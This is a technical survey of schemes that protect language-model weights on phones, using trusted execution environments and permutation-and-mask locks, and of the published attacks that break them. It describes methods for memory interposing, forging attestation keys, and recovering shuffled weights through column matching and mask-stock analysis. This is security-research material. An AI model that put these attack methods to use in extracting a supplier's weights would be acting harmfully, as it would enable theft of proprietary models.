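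1. When the phone starts, it verifies the hypervisor, which takes control of the settings that determine what memory each part of the chip can reach.
2. The hypervisor starts a small virtual machine, but only if the model's supplier has signed its software and the phone is still locked to the manufacturer's system.
3. The virtual machine proves its identity to the supplier's server, which sends the model. It later stores the model encrypted with a key that only it can obtain.
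4. When an app sends a request, the hypervisor assigns the NPU to the virtual machine and lets no other device reach that machine's memory.
5. Before the NPU returns to ordinary apps, the hypervisor resets it to clear any remaining data.

Because the virtual machine runs a stripped-down version of Linux, it can use the NPU maker's existing driver (the software that operates the NPU). Most of the added delay comes from switching between the virtual machine and the normal system, which happens whenever the model uses an operation the NPU does not support. Moon and colleagues reordered the calculations to group these operations. In one small text-generating model, this cut the number of switches from 38 to 20 and the added delay from about 34% to 3%. But they gave the virtual machine only 512 MB of memory, so the experiments do not show how well the design would work for a model of several gigabytes.

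TZ-LLM runs full language models on TrustZone's secure side. A model always works through its layers in the same order, so while the NPU computes one layer, the system can allocate memory for the next, load it from storage and decrypt it. After a request, TZ-LLM keeps the first few layers in secure memory if there is room, so the next request can start at once.

In measurements from FlexServe, a later system that also overlaps these steps, finding memory for an 8-billion-parameter model took 0.57 seconds, loading it 3.27, decrypting it 1.32 and reading a 128-token prompt 2.83. One after another, these steps would take about 8 seconds. Overlapping them perfectly could bring the total close to the 3.27 seconds of the slowest step, but in practice they compete for the same processor and memory.

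The size of the NPU's driver was another difficulty for TZ-LLM. Wang and colleagues estimate that the driver and the parts of Linux it relies on contain more than 60,000 lines of code. If all that code ran on the secure side, a flaw anywhere in it could expose the model. They therefore left scheduling and power management on the normal side and wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts the protected jobs. The secure driver blocks the normal system from controlling the NPU and waits for any unfinished job to end before it lets the NPU read the weights. Otherwise, a hostile job already running on the NPU could copy them.

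FlexServe, from the same institute in Shanghai, doesn't need to find an unbroken block of memory. Its hypervisor can hide any individual page, a small fixed-size piece of memory, from the normal system. Android still controls how much memory the model gets and can reclaim pages after FlexServe wipes them. Getting 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44.

Wang and colleagues had considered and rejected this approach. They found that the extra memory checks slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst while the protection was on, and that the checks did not by themselves stop other devices on the chip from reading the hidden pages. Wu and colleagues, who measured a similar average slowdown of 2.46%, addressed both problems by turning the protection off when nobody is using the model and blocking the other devices separately.

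| System | Models tested | Cost compared with an unprotected model | What the phone would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASGARD (Moon and colleagues) | Image recognition and small text models | 2.01% longer per result for MobileNetV1, an image model | A hypervisor that supports protected virtual machines, memory controls on every device and an NPU that can be reset |
| TZ-LLM (Wang and colleagues) | Four language models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters | Answers written 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly; first word 5% to 28% later on average if both models start from storage | Changes to the operating systems on both sides and to the NPU driver |
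| FlexServe (Wu and colleagues) | Language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Answers written 3.01% more slowly on average | A new hypervisor, changes to the most privileged firmware and a secure app signed by the phone maker |

FlexServe's headline result, a first word 10.05 times sooner on average, comes from a comparison with a plain TrustZone version without an NPU. Compared with a version that already had the NPU and overlapping steps, its speedup was 2.44 times, and this nearly disappeared when the device had plenty of free memory. TZ-LLM also does worse when compared with an unprotected model that is already in memory, taking up to 8.5 times as long to produce the first word. Wang and colleagues point out that few phones have enough memory to keep such a model loaded all the time.

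All three teams used development boards with chips from Rockchip's RK3588 family, so the results may differ on a current phone with a faster NPU. More importantly, an app developer could not install any of these systems, because they change software that only the phone maker or its suppliers can replace. Apple or Google could build something similar for their own phones, but an independent company with a melanoma app would have to persuade the phone makers to do it. Moon and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers had not adopted earlier TEE-based protections.

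### Flaws in the secure side

The protection holds only if the TEE's own software and hardware are sound. TrustZone's record gives some reason for doubt:

- In 2017 researchers at Columbia University used a phone's own controls for processor speed and voltage to cause errors on the secure side. They recovered a secret key without opening the phone.
- A 2020 review of TrustZone software from five suppliers, including Qualcomm and Huawei, found critical vulnerabilities across the systems it examined.
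- In 2022 researchers at Tel Aviv University described a flaw in how Samsung's secure side encrypted other programs' keys, which affected about 100 million Galaxy phones. An attacker could make it use a supposedly fresh number twice, a mistake similar to the one that exposed the PlayStation 3's signing key.

Samsung fixed its flaw, and phone makers can usually correct this kind of software. But they stop updating phones after some years, and a model's supplier may not want to refuse everyone with an outdated phone, just as CyberLink accepted computers without Intel's fixes. Encrypting each phone's stored copy with a different key would not help much, because every customer gets the same weights.

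A language model also gives attackers more code to target than a simple key store does. It adds thousands of lines to the secure side, and that code constantly interacts with an operating system the attacker may control. In ASGARD, for example, the normal operating system relays the NPU's completion signals to the virtual machine. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that false signals could in principle expose some weights, but they think recovering a whole model this way would be difficult, and they suggest a check that would prevent the attack.

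TZ-LLM reveals the sizes of the model's layers and how long its calculations take, which could help an attacker work out the architecture but not the weights. Wang and colleagues knew of no public case of anyone using indirect clues like these to steal a language model from a device. But so few phones run language models in a TEE that this is weak evidence of safety.

### The physical attacks of 2025

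In autumn 2025, three research projects showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the TEEs that cloud companies rely on. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

These processors encrypt protected data before sending it to memory. To save time and space, they use encryption that always produces the same result for the same value at the same address, so someone watching the connection to memory can tell when a value repeats at an address. The processors also do not reliably detect when someone has replaced new encrypted data with old encrypted data.

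Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham, used an interposer that cost about $50. The device behaved normally while the server started and checked its memory, then silently redirected some of the processor's requests. The attack worked on Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP in servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. On Intel machines the researchers could read and change protected data, and on AMD machines they could make an altered virtual machine pass as genuine.

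WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, used second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the encrypted data moving through an Intel server's DDR4 memory without altering it. The researchers recorded this data while the server signed an attestation, the statement that proves which code is running in the TEE. Repeated patterns in the data revealed the secret number used in the signature, and the researchers then calculated the private key with the same equation that had exposed Sony's. With that key, an attacker can forge attestations, as in the PowerDVD attack.

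TEE.fail, by an overlapping team, extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory, again for less than $1,000. It extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers and also worked against AMD's SEV-SNP with the added Ciphertext Hiding defence. The researchers then used forged attestations to defeat Nvidia's protection for AI models on graphics processors, because that protection relies partly on attestation from the server's processor.

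Intel and AMD replied that they had not promised protection against attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan to issue a fix. This position makes some sense in a data centre, where locks, guards and cameras keep most people away from the machines and customers can choose a cloud company they trust. The TEE then mainly has to stop software attacks.

### A phone's owner has the phone

Excluding physical attacks is much harder to justify for a model on a phone. Moon and colleagues presented ASGARD at a conference as protection from "malicious device owners", but in their paper they assume an attacker who uses only software. Wang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, as do Wu and colleagues. All three systems could therefore stop an owner who takes over Android, but none of the groups claims that its system would stop one who opens the phone's case.

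The 2025 attacks would not work on a phone without changes. They targeted particular Intel and AMD designs, and their interposers plugged into a server's memory slots. A phone's memory is soldered in place, often directly on top of the processor, so there is no slot and little exposed wiring. An attacker would need more skill to reach the connection between memory and processor, and might destroy several phones in the process.

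However, someone who did reach the connection might have less work left to do, because TrustZone does not require a phone to encrypt its memory and the weights could cross in readable form. Wang and colleagues also mention cold-boot attacks, which read what remains in memory chips shortly after the power goes off. An owner can work on this in private for as long as they like and buy another phone if the first one breaks. Huang's tap on the first Xbox is probably a closer precedent than the attacks on servers.

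Chip makers could close much of this gap. In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues describe an NPU that treats everything outside the processor chips as untrusted. It encrypts everything it writes to memory, using a counter that changes with every write so that the same value doesn't keep producing the same encrypted result. A separate code reveals whether anyone has altered the data. In simulations, the additions made the NPU 1.63% larger and increased its power use by 6.6%. The design is for an NPU on a separate card. It would also need new chips, so it can't help phones people already own.

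The Xbox One had encrypted memory in 2013, so memory encryption is practical in a consumer product. But a rival might spend far more to extract a valuable model than a player would to copy games.

The model's size makes the problem worse. A film's 16-byte decryption key can stay inside the processor, but eight gigabytes of weights do not fit there and have to pass through memory chips that the owner can physically reach. A TEE that held only a small secret could keep it off those chips, but most of the model would then be in ordinary memory, where the owner could copy it without opening the phone.

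## TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard: the authorization module

If most of a model sits in ordinary memory, its supplier can't stop the phone's owner from copying it, but may be able to make the copy useless. TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard, two designs from a group at Zhejiang University, store the weights in a shuffled order and keep that order secret in the phone's TEE. During each run, a small authorization module in the TEE rearranges the data to match the shuffled weights. Huang and colleagues call this model authorization and describe it as underexplored.

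### Why hiding a few layers was not enough

Earlier designs tried to save time by running only selected parts of a model in the TEE. A model processes data in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices, and applies simpler operations in between, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. DarkneTZ protects the last layer, Serdab protects the first few, and SOTER protects a random fifth of the layers. Magnitude protects the 1% of weights furthest from zero. The phone's owner can copy everything else, but the designers assumed the copy would be of little use without the protected part.

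Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested this assumption on image-recognition models. They took a free model of the same architecture and copied the protected model's exposed weights into it. They then trained this copy on the protected model's answers, using queries that amounted to less than 1% of the original training data. In one test, the TEE protected the first four layers, yet the copy reached 93.94% accuracy, compared with 95.91% for the original. A copy made from only the free model and the answers reached 19.88%.

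Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, attacks on the partial schemes were on average 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as attacks that used no exposed weights. Copying an unprotected model gave a ratio of 4.28, so some of the schemes provided almost no protection.

Zhang and colleagues blame the practice of training the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide. By then, training has changed every layer. Their design, TEESlice, leaves a free public model outside the TEE and puts everything learned from private data into small additions inside the TEE. This reduced the attackers' advantage to 1.23 times.

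TEESlice suits a company that adds a specialized ability to a free model, but not one whose main asset is the model's general ability, because that ability would be in the part left outside the secure hardware. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of protection on language models in *CoreGuard*, and attackers did as well as they did with no protection.

Another option is to disguise all the weights. Adding a random number to each one would hide them well, but the TEE would then have to undo the effect with a multiplication as large as the one the design was meant to avoid, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Designers therefore look for disguises that are quick to undo. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) multiplied groups of weights by secret factors and added random numbers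 in a structured way, and the TEE corrected the result after each disguised layer. On a development board, this increased the running time of small image models by 61% to 221%.

### A lock made by shuffling

Shuffling is quicker to undo because the TEE only has to move numbers around. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applied shuffling to language models.

Suppose a tiny layer receives the numbers (2, 5, 1) and has the weights (1, 0, 3). It multiplies each number by the weight in the same position and adds the results:

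2 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 5

The supplier now moves the last weight to the front, so the stored weights are (3, 1, 0). Someone who copies these weights and uses the original input gets the wrong answer:

2 × 3 + 5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 11

If the authorization module moves the last number of the input to the front too, making it (1, 2, 5), the answer is right again:

1 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 5

In a real model, the input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is 4,096 for LLaMA3-8B, and *W* is a matrix with *d* rows. A permutation matrix, π, represents the shuffle. It has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying *x* by π changes the order of the numbers without changing their values. The transposed matrix, πᵀ, reverses the shuffle when it follows π. The supplier stores πᵀ*W*, which is *W* with its rows in the secret order, and the module provides *x*π:

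(*x*π)(πᵀ*W*) = *x*(ππᵀ)*W* = *xW*

The two shuffles cancel exactly, so the lock should not make the model less accurate. In CoreGuard's tests, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point, which Li and colleagues attribute to rounding.

A matrix with shuffled rows takes its input in the secret order and produces its output in the normal one, while shuffling a matrix's columns puts its output in the secret order. TransLinkGuard uses both, so the attention part of each layer receives data in a secret order, does its main calculations in the normal order, and returns the result in the secret order. Language models also rescale the data within each layer, using its average and spread. The average and spread don't depend on the order of the numbers, so for this step the supplier only has to shuffle the few weights that apply to individual positions.

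Each layer in TransLinkGuard has its own secret order, so the authorization module must rearrange the data each time it passes from one layer to the next.

### Hiding the order from the owner

The phone's owner can see what enters and leaves the TEE. If (2, 5, 1) went in and (1, 2, 5) came out, the secret order would be obvious. Even for a list of 4,096 numbers, a single input with no repeated numbers would reveal the whole order.

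TransLinkGuard prevents this with a one-time mask, a list of random numbers that the module adds to the data. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, had used the same trick for a different purpose. They wanted to hide a user's data from a cloud server that was allowed to know the model. The process in TransLinkGuard has four steps:

1. The phone's graphics or neural processor sends a list of numbers to the authorization module.
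2. The module adds a new random mask, shuffles the result and sends it back.
3. The outside processor multiplies the shuffled list by the shuffled matrix.
4. The module subtracts the effect of the mask and puts the answer in the order that the next layer needs.

In the example, suppose the mask is (4, −3, 7). Adding it to (2, 5, 1) gives (6, 2, 8), and shuffling gives (8, 6, 2). The outside processor multiplies this by the stored weights and gets 8 × 3 + 6 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 30. Multiplying the mask alone by the original weights gives 4 × 1 − 3 × 0 + 7 × 3 = 25. The module subtracts 25 from 30 and gets the correct answer, 5. The owner sees (2, 5, 1) go in and (8, 6, 2) come out, but can't tell from these where each number went.

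The module must use each mask only once. If two lists shared a mask, the owner could subtract one masked list from the other and cancel out the mask. Tramèr and Boneh also calculated with remainders after division by a large prime. In that arithmetic, a random mask makes every possible result equally likely, whereas in ordinary arithmetic an unusually large result would be a clue to the unmasked value.

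Each new mask takes a lot of computation, because finding its effect means multiplying it by the whole matrix, which is the calculation the TEE was supposed to avoid. Li and colleagues propose that the supplier or the TEE do this multiplication in advance, so that it doesn't slow the model down while a user is waiting for an answer.

TransLinkGuard still needs enough masks to use a new one for every token in each of the model's layers. For LLaMA3-8B, which has 32 layers, the effect of one mask is a list of 4,096 numbers, or about 16 KB at four bytes each. A 2,000-token conversation would therefore use up about 1 GB of stored results, and then the phone would have to download or calculate more. A supplier that wanted its model to work offline would be tempted to reuse masks.

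In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found that a LLaMA-3 8B model with a lock of this type took 187 seconds to produce its first token on a server if the TEE calculated new masks on the spot. Mixing new masks from a small stored set reduced this to 3.61 seconds, but it also let the researchers break the lock without guessing the order.

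### One authorization for the whole model

CoreGuard needs far fewer masks because it authorizes the data only once per pass through the model. The layers before the authorization point keep their normal order, and all the layers after it share one secret order. Once the module has put the data in that order, each locked layer passes it to the next in the same order. Li and colleagues call this a propagation protocol. By the same estimate as before, a 2,000-token conversation would use about 33 MB of stored mask effects instead of 1 GB, so a supplier would have less reason to reuse masks.

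There is also much less traffic in and out of the TEE. For LLaMA3-8B with a 128-token input, Li and colleagues give the following figures:

| Design | Transfers between TEE and graphics processor | Data transferred | Share of the model's arithmetic done in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet | 448 | 1.31 GB | 26.15% |
| TransLinkGuard | 155 | 636 MB | 0.00786% |
| CoreGuard | 5 | 20.5 MB | 0.000246% |

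These are counts of operations and transfers, not times measured on a phone, so they don't show how long a user would wait. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on data-centre graphics processors and did not build a version for any particular device. They argue that the module needs only basic functions that every TEE supports, such as storing data and adding lists of numbers. This is an advantage over systems that run the whole model in protected hardware, which need changes to a phone's operating system or firmware. An outside supplier would still need the phone maker's permission to install the module.

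The best place for the single authorization is the middle of the model. The locked layers still work with each other after shuffling, just in a different order. An attacker who can't find the order can instead keep the layers on one side of the authorization point and train new ones to replace those on the other side. In a model with 32 layers, an attacker would have to replace only one layer if the authorization came right after the first layer or right before the last. If it came in the middle, they would have to replace 16, whichever side they kept. Li and colleagues moved the authorization point through each of their test models and found that attacks were more successful when it was near either end.

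This reasoning applies only to attackers who retrain. An attacker who learns the secret order can unlock the model no matter where the authorization takes place. CoreGuard also has just one order to find, while TransLinkGuard has a different one for each layer.

### What CoreGuard's tests found

Li and colleagues locked four freely available models as stand-ins for private ones. The models ranged in size from Qwen2, with 0.5 billion parameters, to LLaMA3, with 8 billion. They then tried to adapt each locked model to four tasks: mathematical word problems (GSM8k), database queries (Spider), medical questions (PubMedQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD).

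Their attacker copies the locked weights into an ordinary model of the same architecture and trains all the weights on examples of the task. Earlier studies usually gave the attacker about 1% of the training data, but here the attacker has all of it. This assumption is reasonable because a company that steals a general-purpose model for its own task may well have plenty of examples.

Without the authorization module or any retraining, the locked models scored 0% in all 16 combinations of model and task. After retraining, their average accuracy was 1.17 times that of a baseline attacker who knew the architecture but had none of the weights. With no protection, it was 9.58 times the baseline. The results for LLaMA3-8B, after training on each task, were as follows:

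| Task | No protection | Last layer in the TEE | CoreGuard | Architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 53.07% | 51.31% | 6.22% | 4.05% |
| Spider | 40.04% | 38.14% | 1.08% | 0.22% |
| PubMedQA | 77.00% | 72.50% | 11.00% | 10.50% |
| SQuAD | 75.91% | 73.81% | 10.01% | 9.71% |

Retraining almost completely repaired a model that was missing its last layer, but achieved very little against CoreGuard. Li and colleagues also tried running the later layers inside the TEE, which protects the same weights without shuffling them. This gave almost the same security as CoreGuard, at 1.18 times the baseline, but the TEE had to do 46.5% of LLaMA3-8B's arithmetic. Against this type of attack, shuffling half the model protected it about as well as hiding that half in the TEE, and took a tiny fraction of the work.

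The result also held when Li and colleagues varied the attack on Qwen2. They gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the data, tried a popular training method that adjusts only a small number of added weights, and locked models that already specialised in a task. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline each time.

TransLinkGuard had done similarly well in its own tests, at 1.01 times the baseline, compared with 2.50 times for unprotected models. These ratios are not comparable with CoreGuard's because several of TransLinkGuard's tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, which even an attacker with no weights often got right.

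### What the upper bound leaves out

The published version of *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, claims "upper-bound security protection with negligible overhead". Protection reaches the upper bound when an attacker with the copied weights does no better than the baseline attacker, who knows only the architecture. The reasoning is that no lock could do more than make the copied weights worthless.

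But this attacker is very weak. PubMedQA questions have three possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score at least a third. The baseline LLaMA3-8B scored 10.5%. It started with no knowledge of language and had to learn everything from one set of examples, so it apparently often failed to give a valid answer. A real company in this position would download a free language model and train that.

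A real attacker would also have the phone and could query the model on it, which CoreGuard's baseline attacker doesn't do. Zhang and colleagues used a more realistic baseline, in which the attacker trains a freely available model on the protected model's answers.

The choice of baseline changes what the results mean. If a rival could reach 30% on GSM8k by training a free model on the locked model's answers, even a perfect lock would not keep the rival below 30%. Retraining the copied weights, which reached only 6.22% against CoreGuard, would still be a poor method, but the rival would use the better one.

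Li and colleagues did not test any attack that trains a separate model on the locked model's answers. It is fair for a lock not to stop such an attack, because no way of storing weights could prevent it. However, they promise in their paper's subtitle to safeguard a model's "foundational capabilities", and they test only whether an attacker can recover those capabilities from the locked weights.

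Even within that narrower aim, the testing has another gap, because the main attack trains on the shuffled weights without first trying to put them back in order. The group's figures for ShadowNet suggest how much this could matter. In the TransLinkGuard paper, attacks on ShadowNet averaged 2.23 times the baseline, compared with 2.50 times for unprotected models. In the CoreGuard paper, they averaged only 1.09 times, although the attacker had far more data. Zhang and colleagues had recovered 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights with the help of a public model. In the TransLinkGuard test, Li and colleagues followed their method and let the attacker start from the recovered weights. The CoreGuard test apparently used the disguised weights unchanged. If so, the same defence looked almost worthless or almost perfect depending on whether the attacker tried to remove the disguise before training.

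Li and colleagues tested two attacks on CoreGuard's own mechanism. In the first, the attacker used the module's inputs and outputs to train a substitute for the secret order. In the second, the attacker trained a replacement for the module together with the part of the layer around it. Li and colleagues report that the first attack never beat the baseline, a model with none of the original weights, and that the second stayed close to it. On GSM8k, for example, a copy of Qwen2 with a substitute order scored 0%, while the baseline scored 1.29%.

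These two failed attacks are weaker evidence of security than they seem. An attack that does worse than training a model from scratch probably failed because of flaws in the attack itself. Training usually improves a model through many small adjustments, which is an awkward way to recover the order of a shuffled list, since each number is either in the right place or not. A method designed for shuffled lists might do much better.

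### Why the number of possible orders says little

TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard both note that the chance of guessing the correct order is 1 in *d*!, the number of ways to arrange *d* items. Three items have 6 possible orders, but for 4,096 items the number of orders is more than 13,000 digits long, which is too many for any computer to try.

The number of possible orders matters only if the attacker has to guess the whole order at once. Newspaper cryptograms, which replace each letter of the alphabet with another, have 26!, or about 400 trillion trillion, possible solutions, yet people solve them quickly. They notice which letters are common and which short words are likely, then work out the letters a few at a time. A shuffle is secure only if the attacker has no similar clues to its order.

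CoreGuard shuffles rows of weights without changing the numbers in them. An attacker who has something to compare the rows with may be able to place each row separately, and comparing every row with every position would take only about 17 million comparisons. Zhou and colleagues note that the weights of a model adapted from a public one stay correlated with the public version, even after shuffling. A model trained entirely in private would not give an attacker this particular clue. The number of possible orders is the same in both cases, so it can't be the measure of security.

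The papers' other, more ambitious mathematical argument is in CoreGuard's appendix, which compares finding the order from the module's inputs and outputs to learning with errors (LWE), a problem many cryptographers trust to be hard. Solving LWE means finding secret numbers from equations whose answers all contain small random errors. The equations use remainders after division by a fixed number, called the modulus.

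To show that a scheme is at least as hard to break as LWE is to solve, a designer must prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve LWE. Li and colleagues go in the other direction, rewriting their own problem until it resembles LWE, and they say that the modulus can be ignored because it is so large. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) examined a similar argument for a related scheme, ArrowCloak, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. They explain that writing a problem in the form of LWE does not make it as hard as LWE, and that a version without the modulus can be solved efficiently under mild conditions. They did not test CoreGuard, and a flawed proof doesn't mean that CoreGuard is easy to break, but it does leave the experiments as the only evidence that CoreGuard is secure.

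### A large program with a very small secret

CoreGuard holds back a correction that the model needs during every run, the second strongest of the four things an owner can hold back. This makes it clearly better than encrypting the model file, because an attacker who searches the phone's memory finds only the locked weights, however long the model runs.

The closest precedent for the authorization module is a dongle that runs part of the program. In both cases, deleting the call to the protected hardware doesn't help the owner, but they can send the hardware requests for as long as they like and study the replies.

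The dongle keeps all the code for its functions in hardware, but CoreGuard leaves the large matrices where the owner can copy them and protects mainly the order that makes them fit together. Recording the order of 4,096 positions takes about 6 KB, while the model is several gigabytes. In this respect the secret is more like a decryption key. An attacker who obtains it can put the whole model back in its normal order and run it anywhere without the module.

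A dongle's function can also be hard to learn in itself. Rearranging a list is one of the easiest functions to learn, and CoreGuard relies on the masks to keep an observer from seeing the rearrangement clearly. A supplier could choose a more complicated correction, but the TEE would then have to do more of the model's arithmetic, and the module is practical on a phone only because it does so little of it.

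## Published attacks on shuffled and masked weights

Between 2025 and September 2026, four research groups published attacks on TransLinkGuard and similar locks. The groups found things that the locks had left unchanged or reused, and none of them guessed the secret order outright or broke into the TEE.

### Directions that survive shuffling

*Game of Arrows*, which Wang, Dong and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, describes a weakness in locks on models that a company has adapted from a public one. (This Wang is not the lead author of *TZ-LLM*.) The weakness is easiest to see if you picture each column of a weight matrix as an arrow. For example, a column containing the weights 3 and 4 is an arrow that goes 3 units across and 4 units up.

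Suppose a company fine-tunes the public model, or trains it further on the company's own data, and this changes the two weights to 3.1 and 3.9. The lock then doubles them to 6.2 and 7.8 and moves the column to another place in the matrix. The column's length and position have changed, but it still points in almost exactly the same direction as the public column it came from.

The clue is much more reliable for real columns, which have hundreds or thousands of weights, because two unrelated arrows in that many dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. Wang and colleagues compared the arrows using cosine distance, which is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at a right angle. The average distance between a private column and its public original was 0.0006. The next closest public column was at 0.80, and a random one was at 0.995. Fine-tuning moves the arrows so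 little because the company wants to keep most of what the public model has learned.

The ArrowMatch attack uses the locked weights, the public model and a set of the protected model's answers amounting to less than 1% of its training data. It returned more than 99.9% of the columns to their original positions. The resulting surrogate models were on average 1.67 times as accurate as those of a black-box attacker, who never sees the private weights. When the weights were not locked, the surrogates were 1.70 times as accurate.

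The locks had looked strong under an easier test, which was to retrain the locked weights as they stood. The TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard papers mainly used this test. When the researchers ran it, the result was only 0.64 times the black-box figure. In one case, TransLinkGuard protected a GPT2-XL language model trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Retraining the locked weights gave 50.92% accuracy, about the same as random guessing. ArrowMatch gave 94.95%, the same accuracy as an attack on the unprotected model.

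Wang and colleagues listed eight existing schemes but attacked only five: SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet. They left out GroupCover because it required too much computation in the TEE, and CoreGuard and KV-Shield because they considered the disguise the same as TransLinkGuard's. It is therefore reasonable to expect CoreGuard to fail in the same circumstances, but neither this paper nor the three later ones include an attack on it.

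TSQP was meant to remove the clue. It is designed for models whose weights are stored as rounded numbers with a scale factor. It keeps the scale factor in the TEE and trains the model to look less like its public parent. But a model that differs too much from its parent loses accuracy, so TSQP could not make it different enough, and ArrowMatch still reached 1.64 times the black-box figure.

### The first repair

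Wang and colleagues proposed their own defense, ArrowCloak, which changes the arrows' directions before shuffling them. It adds a different multiple of one secret arrow to each column. If the secret arrow were (10, −2), adding it once to the column (3.1, 3.9) would give (13.1, 1.9), which points in a different direction.

The TEE can undo this with little computation. For each token, it calculates the effect of the secret arrow once, then subtracts the right multiple of that effect from each output. On a desktop computer with Intel SGX, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, 23.3 seconds inside the TEE, and 4.3 seconds in a version that left the weights undisguised.

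ArrowMatch did badly against ArrowCloak, at 1.10 times the black-box figure. ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving the learning-with-errors problem, which CoreGuard's designers had invoked earlier.

### Noise from a small stock

The next attack, in February 2026, targeted the masks that hide data leaving the TEE. Saini and colleagues studied a system like TransLinkGuard that saves time by preparing a small stock of random lists and their effects in advance. It makes each new mask by mixing the stored lists in fresh random proportions, so no two masks are the same.

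However, the masks vary much less than they appear to, because they are all mixtures of the same ten stored lists. Such mixtures can vary in only ten independent directions, just as blue and yellow paint can make many shades of green but never red. In LLaMA-3 8B, the masked lists have 14,336 numbers, so the masks leave the other 14,326 directions uncovered. An attacker who works out which ten directions the masks occupy can ignore those and read the secret order from the rest. Sony made a related mistake with the PlayStation 3's signatures.

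The attack never worked until the researchers had observed as many masks as there were lists in the stock, after which it always worked. Recovering one layer's secret order took about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and about 101 minutes for LLaMA-3.1 405B. If every layer took as long, the smaller model's 32 layers would take a little over three hours.

Saini and colleagues found that the attack still always succeeded with a bigger stock of lists, and that its running time rose only in proportion to the size of the stock. Memory also limits the stock, since a TEE with 128 MB could hold at most about 56 lists per layer for LLaMA-3 8B. Building each mask from a random selection of the stored lists only made the attack require more observations.

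Unlike ArrowMatch, this attack doesn't need a public model related to the protected one, so it would work just as well on a model that a company had trained entirely in private. It works even if the TEE is perfect, so better hardware security would make no difference. It does require control over what the authorization module receives, which a phone's owner has if they control the operating system. The attack recovers an exact copy of the model, whereas ArrowMatch produces a close substitute.

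The attack works only on the version of TransLinkGuard that reuses a stock of masks. Using a completely new mask each time prevents it. The researchers timed the attack on simulations of the protocol, not on a working phone. They argue that the need for speed would push designers towards the shortcut of reusing a stock, and they cite SOTER as a real example. SOTER checks that the outside processor is returning correct results by slipping in test inputs with known answers, which it builds from ten stored inputs. The researchers could tell the test inputs from the real data, so a processor under an attacker's control could process the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

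### The end of ArrowCloak

ArrowCloak had a similar weakness in its weights. It added a different multiple of the same secret arrow to every column. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify this arrow by examining all the locked columns together. Once the arrow is discounted, the remaining parts of the columns still resemble the public model.

The ArrowRevelio attack needs only the locked file and the public model, without any answers from the protected model or any training data. Across six combinations of model and task, it matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns correctly. The three recovered classification models gave the same answers as the originals 94% to 99.5% of the time, and their accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the originals'. For BERT, a small language model, the complete attack took about 12 seconds.

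In July, an appendix to the paper by Chiang, Zingg and colleagues on MOSAIC, their own masking system, had already identified a flaw in the mathematical argument for ArrowCloak, but they did not try to recover any weights. Liu and colleagues found further errors and also tested the argument's premise that the differences between the private and public weights are random enough. ArrowCloak's designers had checked that these differences looked random enough for the argument to apply. BERT passed those checks in all 73 of its protected layers, but ArrowRevelio still recovered the order of its weights perfectly.

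An obvious response is to use more secret arrows. Liu and colleagues tried this on a BERT model that judged film reviews. They compared how often the recovered model agreed with the original and how much arithmetic the TEE needed for its correction:

| Secret arrows | Agreement with the original model | TEE arithmetic, compared with doing all the protected multiplications inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
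| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 arrows, the stolen model is useless, because its 48% accuracy is about what random guessing would give with two possible answers. But the TEE is then doing as much arithmetic as if it ran all the protected multiplications itself, so the scheme no longer has a purpose. The attack still recovered 99.98% of the order at that setting, so the loss of information about the weights themselves is what protected the model.

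### One weakness in several locks

Most of the protection schemes and attacks published by this time were designed to counter one another. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues looked for what the schemes had in common and found that seven published schemes disguised weights with only four operations: shuffling columns, scaling columns, altering a few individual weights, and adding a low-rank mask.

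LoRO disguises weights using only a low-rank mask, which changes every weight but is built from a few short lists of numbers. For example, a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 weights, but a mask for it can be built from two pairs of 768-number lists, or 3,072 numbers in total. Because the mask is built from so few numbers, the TEE can remove it quickly, but the mask also affects only a few directions, like ArrowCloak's single arrow.

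The researchers proved that any low-compute combination of these four ingredients, regardless of order or repetition, can be rewritten as one that uses each type once. They then designed an attack, called Collapse, against that general form. If the attack works, a designer can't fix the problem by adding more layers of the same ingredients.

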